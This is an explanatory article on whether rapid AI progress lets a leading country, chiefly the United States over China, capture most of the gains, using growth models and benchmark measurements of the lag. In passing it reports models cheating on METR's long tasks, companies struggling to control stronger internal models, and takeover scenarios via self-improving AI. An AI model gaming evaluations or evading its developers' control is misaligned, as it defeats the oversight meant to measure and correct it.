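# Winner-takes-all dynamics in AI: whether rapid progress concentrates the gains in leading countries

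## What "winner takes all" means when countries compete in AI

In a winner-takes-all contest, a small difference in performance or timing gives the leader almost the whole prize. Many politicians and some people in AI companies think countries are in such a contest over artificial intelligence (AI). They believe AI is improving so fast that whichever country leads over the next few years will pull permanently ahead of the others and take most of the power and income the technology brings. The discussion is nearly always about the United States and China, because companies in those two countries build the most capable systems.

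A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, so a model can be at the frontier in spring and well behind it by winter. Compute is the computing power, mainly from specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to train AI models and run them for customers. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, ranks compute as the most important ingredient of AI development, ahead of talent and data.

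An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter, because its developer has published its trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Chinese companies have released many such models, while most leading American companies keep their parameters private and sell access. Distillation means training a model to imitate a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which costs far less than doing the original research. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. Several companies name it as their goal, though researchers do not agree on an exact definition.

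### Winner takes all and its neighbours

An election for a single seat in parliament is a winner-takes-all contest. The candidate with 50.1 per cent of the vote gets the seat and the candidate with 49.9 per cent gets nothing.

In a winner-takes-most contest, the leader gets a disproportionately large share of the rewards for its advantage in performance, but others still benefit. In big tennis tournaments, for example, the champion collects roughly twice the runner-up's prize money, even though only a handful of points may separate them, and players who lose in the first round are still paid.

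First-mover advantage is the benefit of starting early. The first café in a new railway station gets the best spot, and commuters get into the habit of going there. This advantage may help a business win, but it can also wear off. Google, for example, overtook search engines that had started earlier. A monopoly is a market with a single seller, however that seller got there. Most households buy their tap water from a monopoly that never had to compete for its position.

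A formula that the economist Gordon Tullock used in 1980 makes the difference between "all" and "most" exact. Tullock applied it to the chance of winning a contest, but it works equally well for shares of a prize. If the leader performs at level x and the follower at level y, then

leader's share = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

where r stands for how sharply the contest rewards being better. Suppose the leader is 10 per cent better than the follower. With r = 1 the leader gets 52 per cent of the prize, in proportion to performance. With r = 10 the share is 72 per cent, which is winner takes most. With r = 50 it is over 99 per cent. The leader is equally good in all three cases. So even a perfectly accurate measurement of how far one country's AI is ahead would leave open how much of the prize comes with the lead, and anyone who believes in winner takes all needs a separate reason to think that r is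 high.

### Where the idea comes from

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen offered such a reason for labour markets. He argued that a few performers earn vastly more than colleagues who are nearly as good when two conditions hold. First, buyers do not accept quantity in place of quality, so several mediocre singers cannot replace one great one. Second, technology such as records or television lets one performer serve an enormous audience for little more effort than a small one. Nearly everybody then buys from the best, and a slight difference in talent becomes a huge difference in income.

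Robert Frank and Philip Cook argued in *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995) that markets of this sort had spread from sport and entertainment into law, finance, publishing and other professions. Rewards in these markets depend on being better than competitors, however good everyone is. They thought this was wasteful because too many people enter such contests and then spend heavily on overtaking each other.

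AI fits Rosen's account only in part. A company can copy a trained model almost for free, though each use takes some compute. It is less clear whether buyers insist on the best model, since a cheaper, slightly weaker one will do for many jobs. Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* describes worry in Washington about Chinese open-weight models because they are nearly as powerful as American ones and cost users a fraction as much.

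Governments are alarmed by the version of this idea that concerns power, which owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a superiority large enough to allow complete world domination. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, by Sam Roggeveen, quotes Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, on two ways to gain such an advantage. An AI far beyond human ability might use cyberattacks to cripple an enemy's command-and-control systems. Or it might keep improving itself, perhaps within weeks or hours, until the laboratory or state controlling it had a scientific lead that nobody could close.

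This is a much stronger claim than Rosen's. A singer who comes second can keep singing and may come first next year, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage could stop its rivals from competing at all. Self-improving AI is also supposed to make the lead itself grow, whereas a small, constant lead is enough to explain the large rewards in a superstar market.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine. On this view, AI systems take over most AI research, so progress depends on how good those systems already are, and the leader's advantage grows by itself. The leader then uses its AI to develop new weapons and defences, until it can easily neutralise any opponent and shut down other countries' AI programmes by threat or by force. The paper cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks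 a lead of mere months could be decisive if progress becomes fast enough. It also cites a prediction in a pitch to Anthropic's investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" afterwards.

### The belief in the politics of 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the AI industry should slow down to give safety measures time to catch up. When a reporter asked President Donald Trump about the idea the next day, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He repeated the line on his social network, Truth Social. On 29 September he again described a winner-takes-all contest, saying there would be a winner and a loser and "you're probably not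 going to have a second place", in remarks that appear in Mint's *Trump's AI game plan*.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Washington on 8 September that if China were to pull away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", and indicated that the large American defence budget would not protect the country. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in March that the nation at the forefront of AI would be the pre-eminent military power, according to National Herald's *Donald Trump touts AI lead, hits China and Europe on energy*.

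These remarks are good evidence that the belief has influence, but they do little to show that it is true. Trump was answering calls to slow down. According to Bloomberg, Bessent seemed to be addressing Americans who object to data centres near their homes. Both men had a policy to defend, and neither explained in these remarks how a lead in AI would make everything else irrelevant.

People in Washington also mean different things by winning. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, said in September 2025 that the race comes down to market share, meaning that the world should run on American chips and models (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership*, 2025). Countries that finish second or third in a race for market share can still hold part of the market.

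Chinese President Xi Jinping has said nothing as blunt as Trump has. But China "very much sees it as a race" and regards AI as a way to maximise power, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a research institute in Berlin, who is quoted in MyJoyOnline's *AI superpower ambitions take centre stage as Trump and Xi meet*. China's foreign ministry publicly calls for open and inclusive development and warns against "vicious competition", as Republic World's *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'* reports. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, was more combative. He told a conference in Malaysia that China would never allow any country to achieve AI dominance, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. Gao evidently thinks the United States is serious about seeking dominance and that a determined rival can prevent it.

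### Doubts about the finish line

The most common objection to the winner-takes-all view is that AI has no finish line. *Beyond the Space Race*, Max Scott's commentary for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, traces the race metaphor to "winner-takes-all capitalism" and argues that it suits AI badly. The commentary responds to the American government's AI plan of July 2025, whose title begins "Winning the AI Race". The space race had milestones, such as reaching orbit and landing on the moon, and everyone could see who got there first, whereas AI development is continuous. Scott thinks AGI cannot serve as the finish line either, because people disagree about what it is and may recognise it only gradually. Being first may therefore bring an advantage that soon fades.

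Anthropic's May 2026 paper also says that the word "race" falsely implies a finish line. It describes an ongoing contest on four fronts, which are the capability of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and each country's political stability through the economic change. The paper ranks capability as the most important, but says a country with slightly weaker models could still come out ahead by putting them to use faster. It nevertheless urges the United States and its allies to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, through tighter controls on chips and action against distillation. One reason it gives is that companies and governments in a close contest would feel pressure to skip safety precautions. Another is that an advantage in compute compounds. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these measures because it sells frontier models in competition with Chinese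 companies.

It is consistent to deny that the AI race has a finish line and still want a large lead, because a lead that widens every year benefits the leader even if the race never ends. The lack of a finish line is evidence against a single prize that someone wins on a particular day, but not against a lead that widens itself. Scott's other suggestion, that the advantage of being first fades, matters more to that second idea. Scott infers this from the continuous character of AI development and offers no measurements.

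If an American laboratory built a superintelligent AI, Wang thinks Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely. Unless the advantage were decisive at once, the United States would then lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb. Roggeveen argues that being first with the bomb mattered a great deal in the Second World War, but that it is less clear that coming second, third or fourth did countries much harm in the Cold War. Whether the winner takes all in AI therefore depends partly on whether the situation of the United States and China is more like the Second World War or the Cold War.

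Lizzi Lee, a China analyst at the Asia Society Policy Institute, questions how much a lead at the frontier is worth. In the MyJoyOnline report, Lee says the United States may keep that lead while China gains enormous economic and geopolitical leverage by making capable AI cheap and available everywhere.

### The argument in five premises

People who disagree about winner takes all are often disagreeing about different steps of one argument. To reach the conclusion that the leading country pulls away for good and takes most of the benefits, the argument needs five premises:

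1. AI improves exponentially or faster. Its capability grows by a constant percentage each year, or by a percentage that itself rises.
2. A lead compounds. Being ahead now makes a country improve faster than its rivals later on, for instance because better models help to build the next ones.
3. Followers cannot copy fast enough. Publication, trade, distillation and theft pass on the leader's advances more slowly than the leader makes new ones.
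4. The lead converts into military or economic dominance. Having better models gives a country real power over others.
5. The leading country keeps the gains. The income and other benefits stay mostly at home and do not flow to users and firms abroad.

Each premise can fail on its own. AI progress might level off, and followers would then catch up a little later. Two countries might both improve exponentially at the same rate, which would keep the follower the same number of months behind. A leader's research might compound while followers cancel the gain by copying. This seems to have happened so far by Anthropic's own account, which says that Chinese laboratories have stayed close by distilling American models and getting round chip controls. Even a lasting lead might not lead to dominance. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years, and it did not come to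 dominate the world. A country might also have the best models and the strongest army while much of the new income went to foreign hospitals, factories and farms that used its AI cheaply.

An argument that depends on five steps is less likely to be true than any one of them. If each step had, for example, an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). Some claims do not need all five steps. Wright's prediction about military power does not depend on who earns the income from AI, and Krishnan's goal of a large market share does not require one country to dominate others.

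The dominance doctrine also rests on an assumption missing from the list. As Amadori and colleagues point out, its supporters expect that the builders of a superintelligent AI can control it. Other experts expect humanity to lose control of such a system, which they think would endanger the country that built it first as much as any other.

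## What exponential growth does to a lead

The winner-takes-all argument does not follow from its first premise, that AI improves exponentially, although many people who accept the premise think the rest follows almost automatically. If two countries' AI improves by the same percentage every year, the leader stays ahead by the same factor.

Suppose country A has 200 units of some AI capability, country B has 100, and both double every year. After five years A has 6,400 and B has 3,200. The difference has grown from 100 units to 3,200, which looks dramatic on a chart, but A is still exactly twice as capable as B. In symbols, if both grow at rate g, then

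ratio = A·e^(gt) / (B·e^(gt)) = A / B

and time drops out. The absolute difference can matter when a job takes a fixed amount of capability. If searching all of a country's software for flaws took 3,000 units, A could eventually do it with its surplus over B alone. By then, though, B could do it too.

### From months to a ratio

People usually describe a gap in AI as a time lead, the number of months before the follower reaches the level the leader has now. If both countries move along the same exponential curve, the leader is ahead by whatever the curve gains in that time. For a time lead L and a doubling time D,

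capability ratio = e^(gL) = 2^(L/D)

If capability doubles every six months, a leader seven months ahead is 7/6 of a doubling ahead and has 2.2 times the follower's capability. If capability doubles every three months, the same lead gives the leader 5.0 times the follower's capability. Faster growth therefore widens the gap in capability even if the follower stays seven months behind.

| Time lead | Ratio if capability doubles every 6 months | Ratio if it doubles every 3 months |
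|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 12 months | 4 | 16 |
| 24 months | 16 | 256 |
| 36 months | 64 | 4,096 |

The 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants the United States to lock in could mean a factor of 4 or 256.

The formula assumes a steady doubling time. When progress accelerates, the result depends on when each country speeds up. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and both countries' doubling time drops from six months to three on the same day, perhaps because somebody has published a better training method. The ratio stays at 2.2 but the time lead halves to three and a half months, so a shrinking time lead doesn't prove that the follower is closing the ratio. If each country instead speeds up only when its own AI reaches a certain level, the leader gets seven months of fast growth while the follower is still slow, and the ratio climbs to 5.0 and stays there.

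### Growth that speeds up, and growth that slows

Superexponential growth is growth whose percentage rate itself rises over time. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay about national economies, uses a simple formula for it:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k·Y0·t)

Here Y0 is the starting size, and the growth rate at any moment is k times the current size, so a country twice as big grows at twice the percentage rate. If the leader starts at size 2 and the follower at size 1, with k = 0.01 and time in years, the leader initially grows at 2 per cent a year and the follower at 1 per cent.

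| Year | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

The time lead in this example never changes. The follower reaches the leader's starting size of 2 in year 50, so it starts 50 years behind, and it is still 50 years behind in year 49. The ratio between their sizes grows so large because 50 years of growth multiplies size by far more late in the curve than at the beginning.

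The formula makes the leader infinitely large in year 50, so it can describe a real country or technology only for a while. It also assumes that each country's growth depends only on its own strength. Forethought considers this assumption unrealistic because it leaves out trade and the copying of technology.

The opposite happens when growth slows towards a ceiling. Suppose capability follows an S-shaped curve, doubling every six months at first and then levelling off, with the follower seven months behind on the same curve. When the leader reaches 10 per cent of the ceiling, it is 2.1 times as capable as the follower. That ratio falls to 1.6 when the leader is at 50 per cent and 1.1 at 90 per cent. It falls even though the follower stays seven months behind, because the leader slows down first.

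### Which kind of growth AI shows

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The top score rose by about 6 points a year until September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Since then it has risen by a steady 14 points a year. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137 in September 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. As of 1 September 2026, no model in Epoch's data had scored higher.

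Whether a straight line on the index represents slower progress than an exponential depends on the scale. Epoch set the scale by giving one model 130 points and another 150. It has no true zero, so a score of 160 is not twice a score of 80. Epoch's method treats a model's result on a test as an S-shaped function of the model's capability minus the test's difficulty, so every extra point multiplies the odds of success on a given test by the same factor. A linear rise in the index is therefore an exponential rise in those odds.

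METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models, uses a scale with a true zero to measure how long a task a model can handle. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff pay skilled people to do a large set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and average the times of those who succeed. They then run each AI model six times on every task and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50 per cent chance of success. The horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people, and the model itself usually works several times faster. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third,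 always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR (2026) found that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. For the period since 2023, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a shorter doubling time of 129 days (95 per cent confidence interval 104 to 158 days), based on METR's data file.

METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presented results from a harder set of tasks on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This doubling time, about 110 days, lies inside the earlier interval, so it does not prove that progress sped up again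 in 2026. A seven-month lead meant a factor of 2 in task length when the doubling time was seven months, and would mean a factor of nearly 4 at 3.6 months.

These figures are least reliable at the high end. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) points out that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few that could show its upper limit. In the set that METR introduced in January 2026, people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and METR estimated the times for the rest. Models also cheat, and according to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on those long tasks as illegitimate. The November update added much longer tasks, which should help METR estimate upper limits.

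The two scales agree better than their shapes suggest. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80 per cent success. Fourteen points a year would then be 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's figure. So a follower who stays seven months behind consistently trails by 8 points on Epoch's scale and by a factor of about 3 on METR's. The time lead is the same on both scales, because the follower reaches the leader's present level on the same day whichever one is used.

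It is harder to tell whether the growth is exponential or superexponential. METR compared curves for models from 2019 to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve like the formula above. It saw no sign of the slowdown that marks an S-shaped curve, although the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight curves predicted later results from earlier ones on four measures of progress. Progress had accelerated on three of the measures, and the best description was two separate straight lines, with the one for reasoning models two to three times as steep. Several curves that keep bending upwards did nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine the exact form. The three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where training is easier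 because a computer can check the answers. On the fourth, models had only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and progress showed no acceleration.

METR also found signs of acceleration in internal data that Anthropic let it examine. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), on the company's own version of Epoch's index. The estimate includes unreleased models, which public charts leave out, and METR attributes most of the current speed-up to the use of AI in research. But METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Naam adds that Anthropic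 was partly catching up with the frontier.

The hyperbolic formula would produce a doubling of the growth rate during the rise, but over a year, a single step from one exponential to a faster one would look the same. The public data fit exponential growth with one such step in 2024 and show no sign of a ceiling. Anthropic's figures are the best evidence for superexponential growth, but they cover one company and a short period.

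Some researchers expect time horizons in particular to grow superexponentially. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd reasons that an AI that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do so over several months too. But this growth might be due more to how time horizons are measured than to how capable the AI is. A model that could complete tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, even if it did them no better than a competent person.

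### What a doubling is worth

Doubling a model's time horizon does not make it twice as useful. In a simple version of METR's curve, the odds of success equal the time horizon divided by the length of the task. When the horizon rises from four hours to eight, the success rate on a ten-minute task rises from 96 to 98 per cent, and on an eight-hour task from 33 to 50 per cent. The success rate nearly doubles only on tasks far beyond the model's reach, where it remains low. On a 160-hour task, about a month's work, it rises from 2.4 to 4.8 per cent.

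Real work shows a similar difference. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's AI agents completed unaided 23 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours in March and 46 per cent in October. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, METR's time horizon would have grown nearly fourfold over the same seven months. The agents' success rate varied with the type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

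Tasks that call for judgment are even harder for AI models. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Naam calculates that models reach 80 per cent success on real research tasks only about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The horizons predicted from Epoch's index are 33 and 41 times longer. This gap matters less for a contest between countries than it seems to, because an error that shrinks both countries' horizons by the same factor does not change the ratio between them. Naam also finds that the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. This matters more, because slower growth makes the same time lead worth less.

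The value of a lead also depends on the job. Suppose two teams use AI to search the same program for the same flaw, one to break in and the other to repair it. The team that finds it first gets what it wants, and the other gets nothing. If luck plays little part, a model that is 5 per cent faster wins nearly every time, and one that is twice as fast does hardly any better. If a hospital instead wants to translate a short letter to a patient, models with time horizons of four and eight hours will both do it well, and the hospital may as well choose the cheaper one.

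In Tullock's formula for sharing a prize, the exponent r is high for the search for the flaw and low for the translation. With r = 50, a model that is 5 per cent better than its rival gets 92 per cent of the prize. With r = 0.1, a model that is five times as good as its rival gets only 54 per cent.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei writes that a nation with powerful AI facing one three years behind could be like World War II Marines facing medieval swordsmen. Three years is ten doublings of task length at 3.6 months each, a factor of 1,024. At the older seven-month pace, the factor is about 35. Neither factor measures fighting strength. Even if the comparison is right for three years, it does not apply to a country seven months behind, where the factor is at most about 4.

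## How large the American lead over China is

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese AI models between four and eight months behind the best American ones, although a few put them almost level. The estimates differ partly because researchers use different tests and partly because they use different rules to convert scores into a lead.

### What the measurements show

Epoch AI has the longest record of the gap. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese model and counts back to the last day when the leading American model was no better. It treats scores within one point on its index as equal. By this measure, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months up to December 2025. The gap ranged from 4 to 14 months and was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released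 that April. Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, passed it in January 2026, nine months after o3's release.

Epoch AI also compares the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. It found that the open-weight models lagged by an average of four months from January to May 2026.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests. In May 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI used nine tests in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and combined the results with much the same statistical method as Epoch uses for its index. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed at the level of GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own published results had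 suggested that it was level with American models only two months old.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, and notes that its chart shows a widening gap where other measurements show a steady one. However, CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which makes favouritism harder. Its next finding was also more favourable to China. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a Chinese model from June 2026 matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On cybersecurity, it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

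Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached similar figures for cybersecurity. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in July 2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack simulated computer networks without help, including one attack of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in these attacks as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also warns that open-weight models may not repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

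Percentages make the lead look much smaller. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put it at 2.7 per cent in March. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3 per cent in October, down from about 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. The October figure compares the top scores on LiveBench, a collection of questions, puzzles and tasks. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

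By late November the lead looked large again. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 on its Intelligence Index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports these scores and says the gap could grow to nine months, as Chinese companies lose access to rented chips and find American models harder to distil. It also cites Epoch's estimate that two slightly older models, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, are six to seven months apart. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the preceding weeks, which moved Chinese models down a little, so the November scores are not comparable with those from the summer.

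### Why the estimates disagree

Strong models all score close to 100 per cent on easy tests, so these tests can hide the gap between them. In CAISI's trial, GPT-5.5 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by at most 7 percentage points on six of the nine tests, including three mathematics tests on which both models scored 96 per cent or more. On the other three, GPT-5.5 won by 33 points on abstract reasoning, 34 on rewriting programs in another programming language, and 39 on hacking.

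CAISI's overall scores of 1,260 for GPT-5.5 and 800 for DeepSeek mean that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task. An advantage of that size hardly shows on an easy test, where it would raise a score of 97 per cent to 99.8 per cent, but on a hard test it would raise a score of 32 per cent to 87 per cent.

A percentage gap also doesn't measure the lead in time. Three per cent on LiveBench might be a few weeks of progress or most of a year, depending on how fast the top score was rising.

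The measured lead also depends on the choice of tests, and developers choose which results to publish. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 tests. The model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. The blogger scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that 24 of the 35 tests concerned images or work as an agent. None concerned cybersecurity, and hardly any involved serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, early results placed Kimi K3 behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

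Chinese models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are secret. Z.ai placed the programming ability of its GLM-5.2 model between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. On CAISI's own secret software test, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 per cent. Epoch AI sees the same pattern in open-weight models generally and thinks their developers may tune them more heavily to the public tests. If so, an index that relies on public tests understates the American lead.

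Even with the same index and scores, the lead in months depends on how it is calculated. The open-weight models that Epoch placed four months behind the frontier trailed it by 8 points on Epoch's index. The frontier gains 14 points a year, so 8 points equal about seven months of progress.

Most of the difference arises because Epoch uses a lenient rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up with an older closed one. Scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculates them many times on random samples of the test results. The open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. Under a stricter rule that requires its main score to be higher, the average gap is six months.

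The remaining month may be due to when Epoch starts counting. It counts from the last day an old record stood, which can be months after the model that set it came out. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about 8 points apart, and OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart. So people can reasonably describe the same 8-point gap as four, six, seven or eight and a half months.

### Kimi K3, third in July and ninth in September

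Companies release a new model every few weeks or months, so each country's best score rises in steps. On 15 July 2026, the best Chinese model was 9 points behind the best American model on Epoch AI's index. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 the next day, and the gap shrank to 5 points.

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared a day later, after Kimi K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages in a ranking by the evaluation company Arena. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that it was the first Chinese model to top that ranking. On Artificial Analysis' broader index, Kimi K3 came third, behind the same two American models.

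By mid-September, Kimi K3 ranked ninth. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had all released stronger models in the meantime, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. Kimi K3 had not matched the leading American models in July either. Its score on Epoch's index lies between those of two OpenAI models from February and March, so it was four to five months behind when it was released.

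The estimates that scaling01 made for Kimi K3 in July show how far the answer depends on the method.

| How the lag is measured | Months behind |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's index, compared with the nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis's index, compared with the American trend | 2.9 |
| Epoch's index, compared with the nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch's index, compared with the American trend | 6.1 |
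| Epoch's index, time for Chinese models to match Mythos Preview | 11 |

Agent tasks and short programming tasks make up 58 per cent of Artificial Analysis's index, so scaling01 treats it as a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers Epoch's index for general ability.

The 11 months in the last row measure something different from the other figures. When people say that China is five months behind, they usually mean that American companies reached China's present level five months ago. The 11 months are a forecast of how long China will need to reach the present American level, counted from Mythos Preview's launch in April 2026 to March 2027, with a range of roughly 9 to 14 months.

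Forecasts of this kind are unreliable. Based on trends as of July, scaling01 calculated that Chinese models would overtake American ones on Artificial Analysis's index in late 2027. The November scores, 65 for the United States and 47 for China, make that look much less likely, even allowing for the change of method.

A comparison made at a single point in time favours whichever country has just released a model. Bloomberg Intelligence made its comparison soon after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, and Tom's Hardware made its own after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Release timing has less effect on averages over many months, so Epoch's average lead of seven months is a better guide to the usual size of the lead than October's 3 per cent or November's 18 points. Epoch's average ends in December 2025, but the later estimates by CAISI, AISI and Epoch itself are mostly within two or three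 months of it.

### Models that the public cannot use

Nearly all these comparisons leave out the models that companies keep to themselves. Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview, though perhaps not the final version, from 24 February 2026. The company launched it on 7 April as part of a security project called Glasswing. Epoch's index has no score for it, but scaling01 estimates that it would score 161, with a range of 158 to 166. The first model in Epoch's data to score that high was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, on 23 April. If the estimate is right, Anthropic had a model at that level about two months before one appeared in Epoch's data.

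The delay may be getting longer. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that they have struggled to control these stronger models in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release the strongest of them safely, and some are discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only.

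The report is based on insiders' accounts and gives no test scores, so outsiders cannot use it to estimate the lead in months. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, although they publish the parameters of most of their best ones. But if American companies hold models back for longer than Chinese companies do, the gap could appear to close on public tests while the actual gap widens.

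This hidden lead matters more for some purposes than for others. An unreleased model earns nothing from customers, but it can speed up its owner's research, and a government might use it for defence. Rivals also cannot distil it, because they cannot query it.

### A forecast from 2023

Anthropic's pitch to investors, which predicted that nobody would catch the leaders of 2025 and 2026, reportedly dates from 2023. The prediction is about the years after 2026, so it can't be settled yet. But if it were coming true, one company should be pulling away by now.

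The leading company has changed repeatedly. OpenAI had the highest score in Epoch AI's data at the start of 2025. Google took the lead in March, OpenAI regained it in April, and Google led again for three weeks in November and December. OpenAI then led until Anthropic passed it in June 2026, by so little that Epoch's margins of error for the two models overlap almost entirely.

Companies outside this group have also moved closer to the leader. Meta's best model was about 12 points behind in April 2025, and its Muse Spark was 6 points behind a year later. Anthropic was nearly 6 points behind OpenAI in August 2025, ten months before it took first place.

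American companies have always held first place on Epoch's index, and Chinese models have ranked first only on particular tests, such as Arena's. But China has not fallen far behind. The best model of 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, was released in December and scored 155. Seven months later, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 157.

The winner-takes-all prediction has so far held up poorly for companies. For countries, the evidence fits an American lead over China that lasts without growing. That lead is enough to keep the United States in first place, but there is no sign of the predicted runaway advantage.

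### How large a lead would be enough

AISI treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for the people who defend computer networks to prepare. They can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before anyone can download a similarly capable model and strip out its safeguards. For this purpose, it doesn't matter which country the open-weight model comes from.

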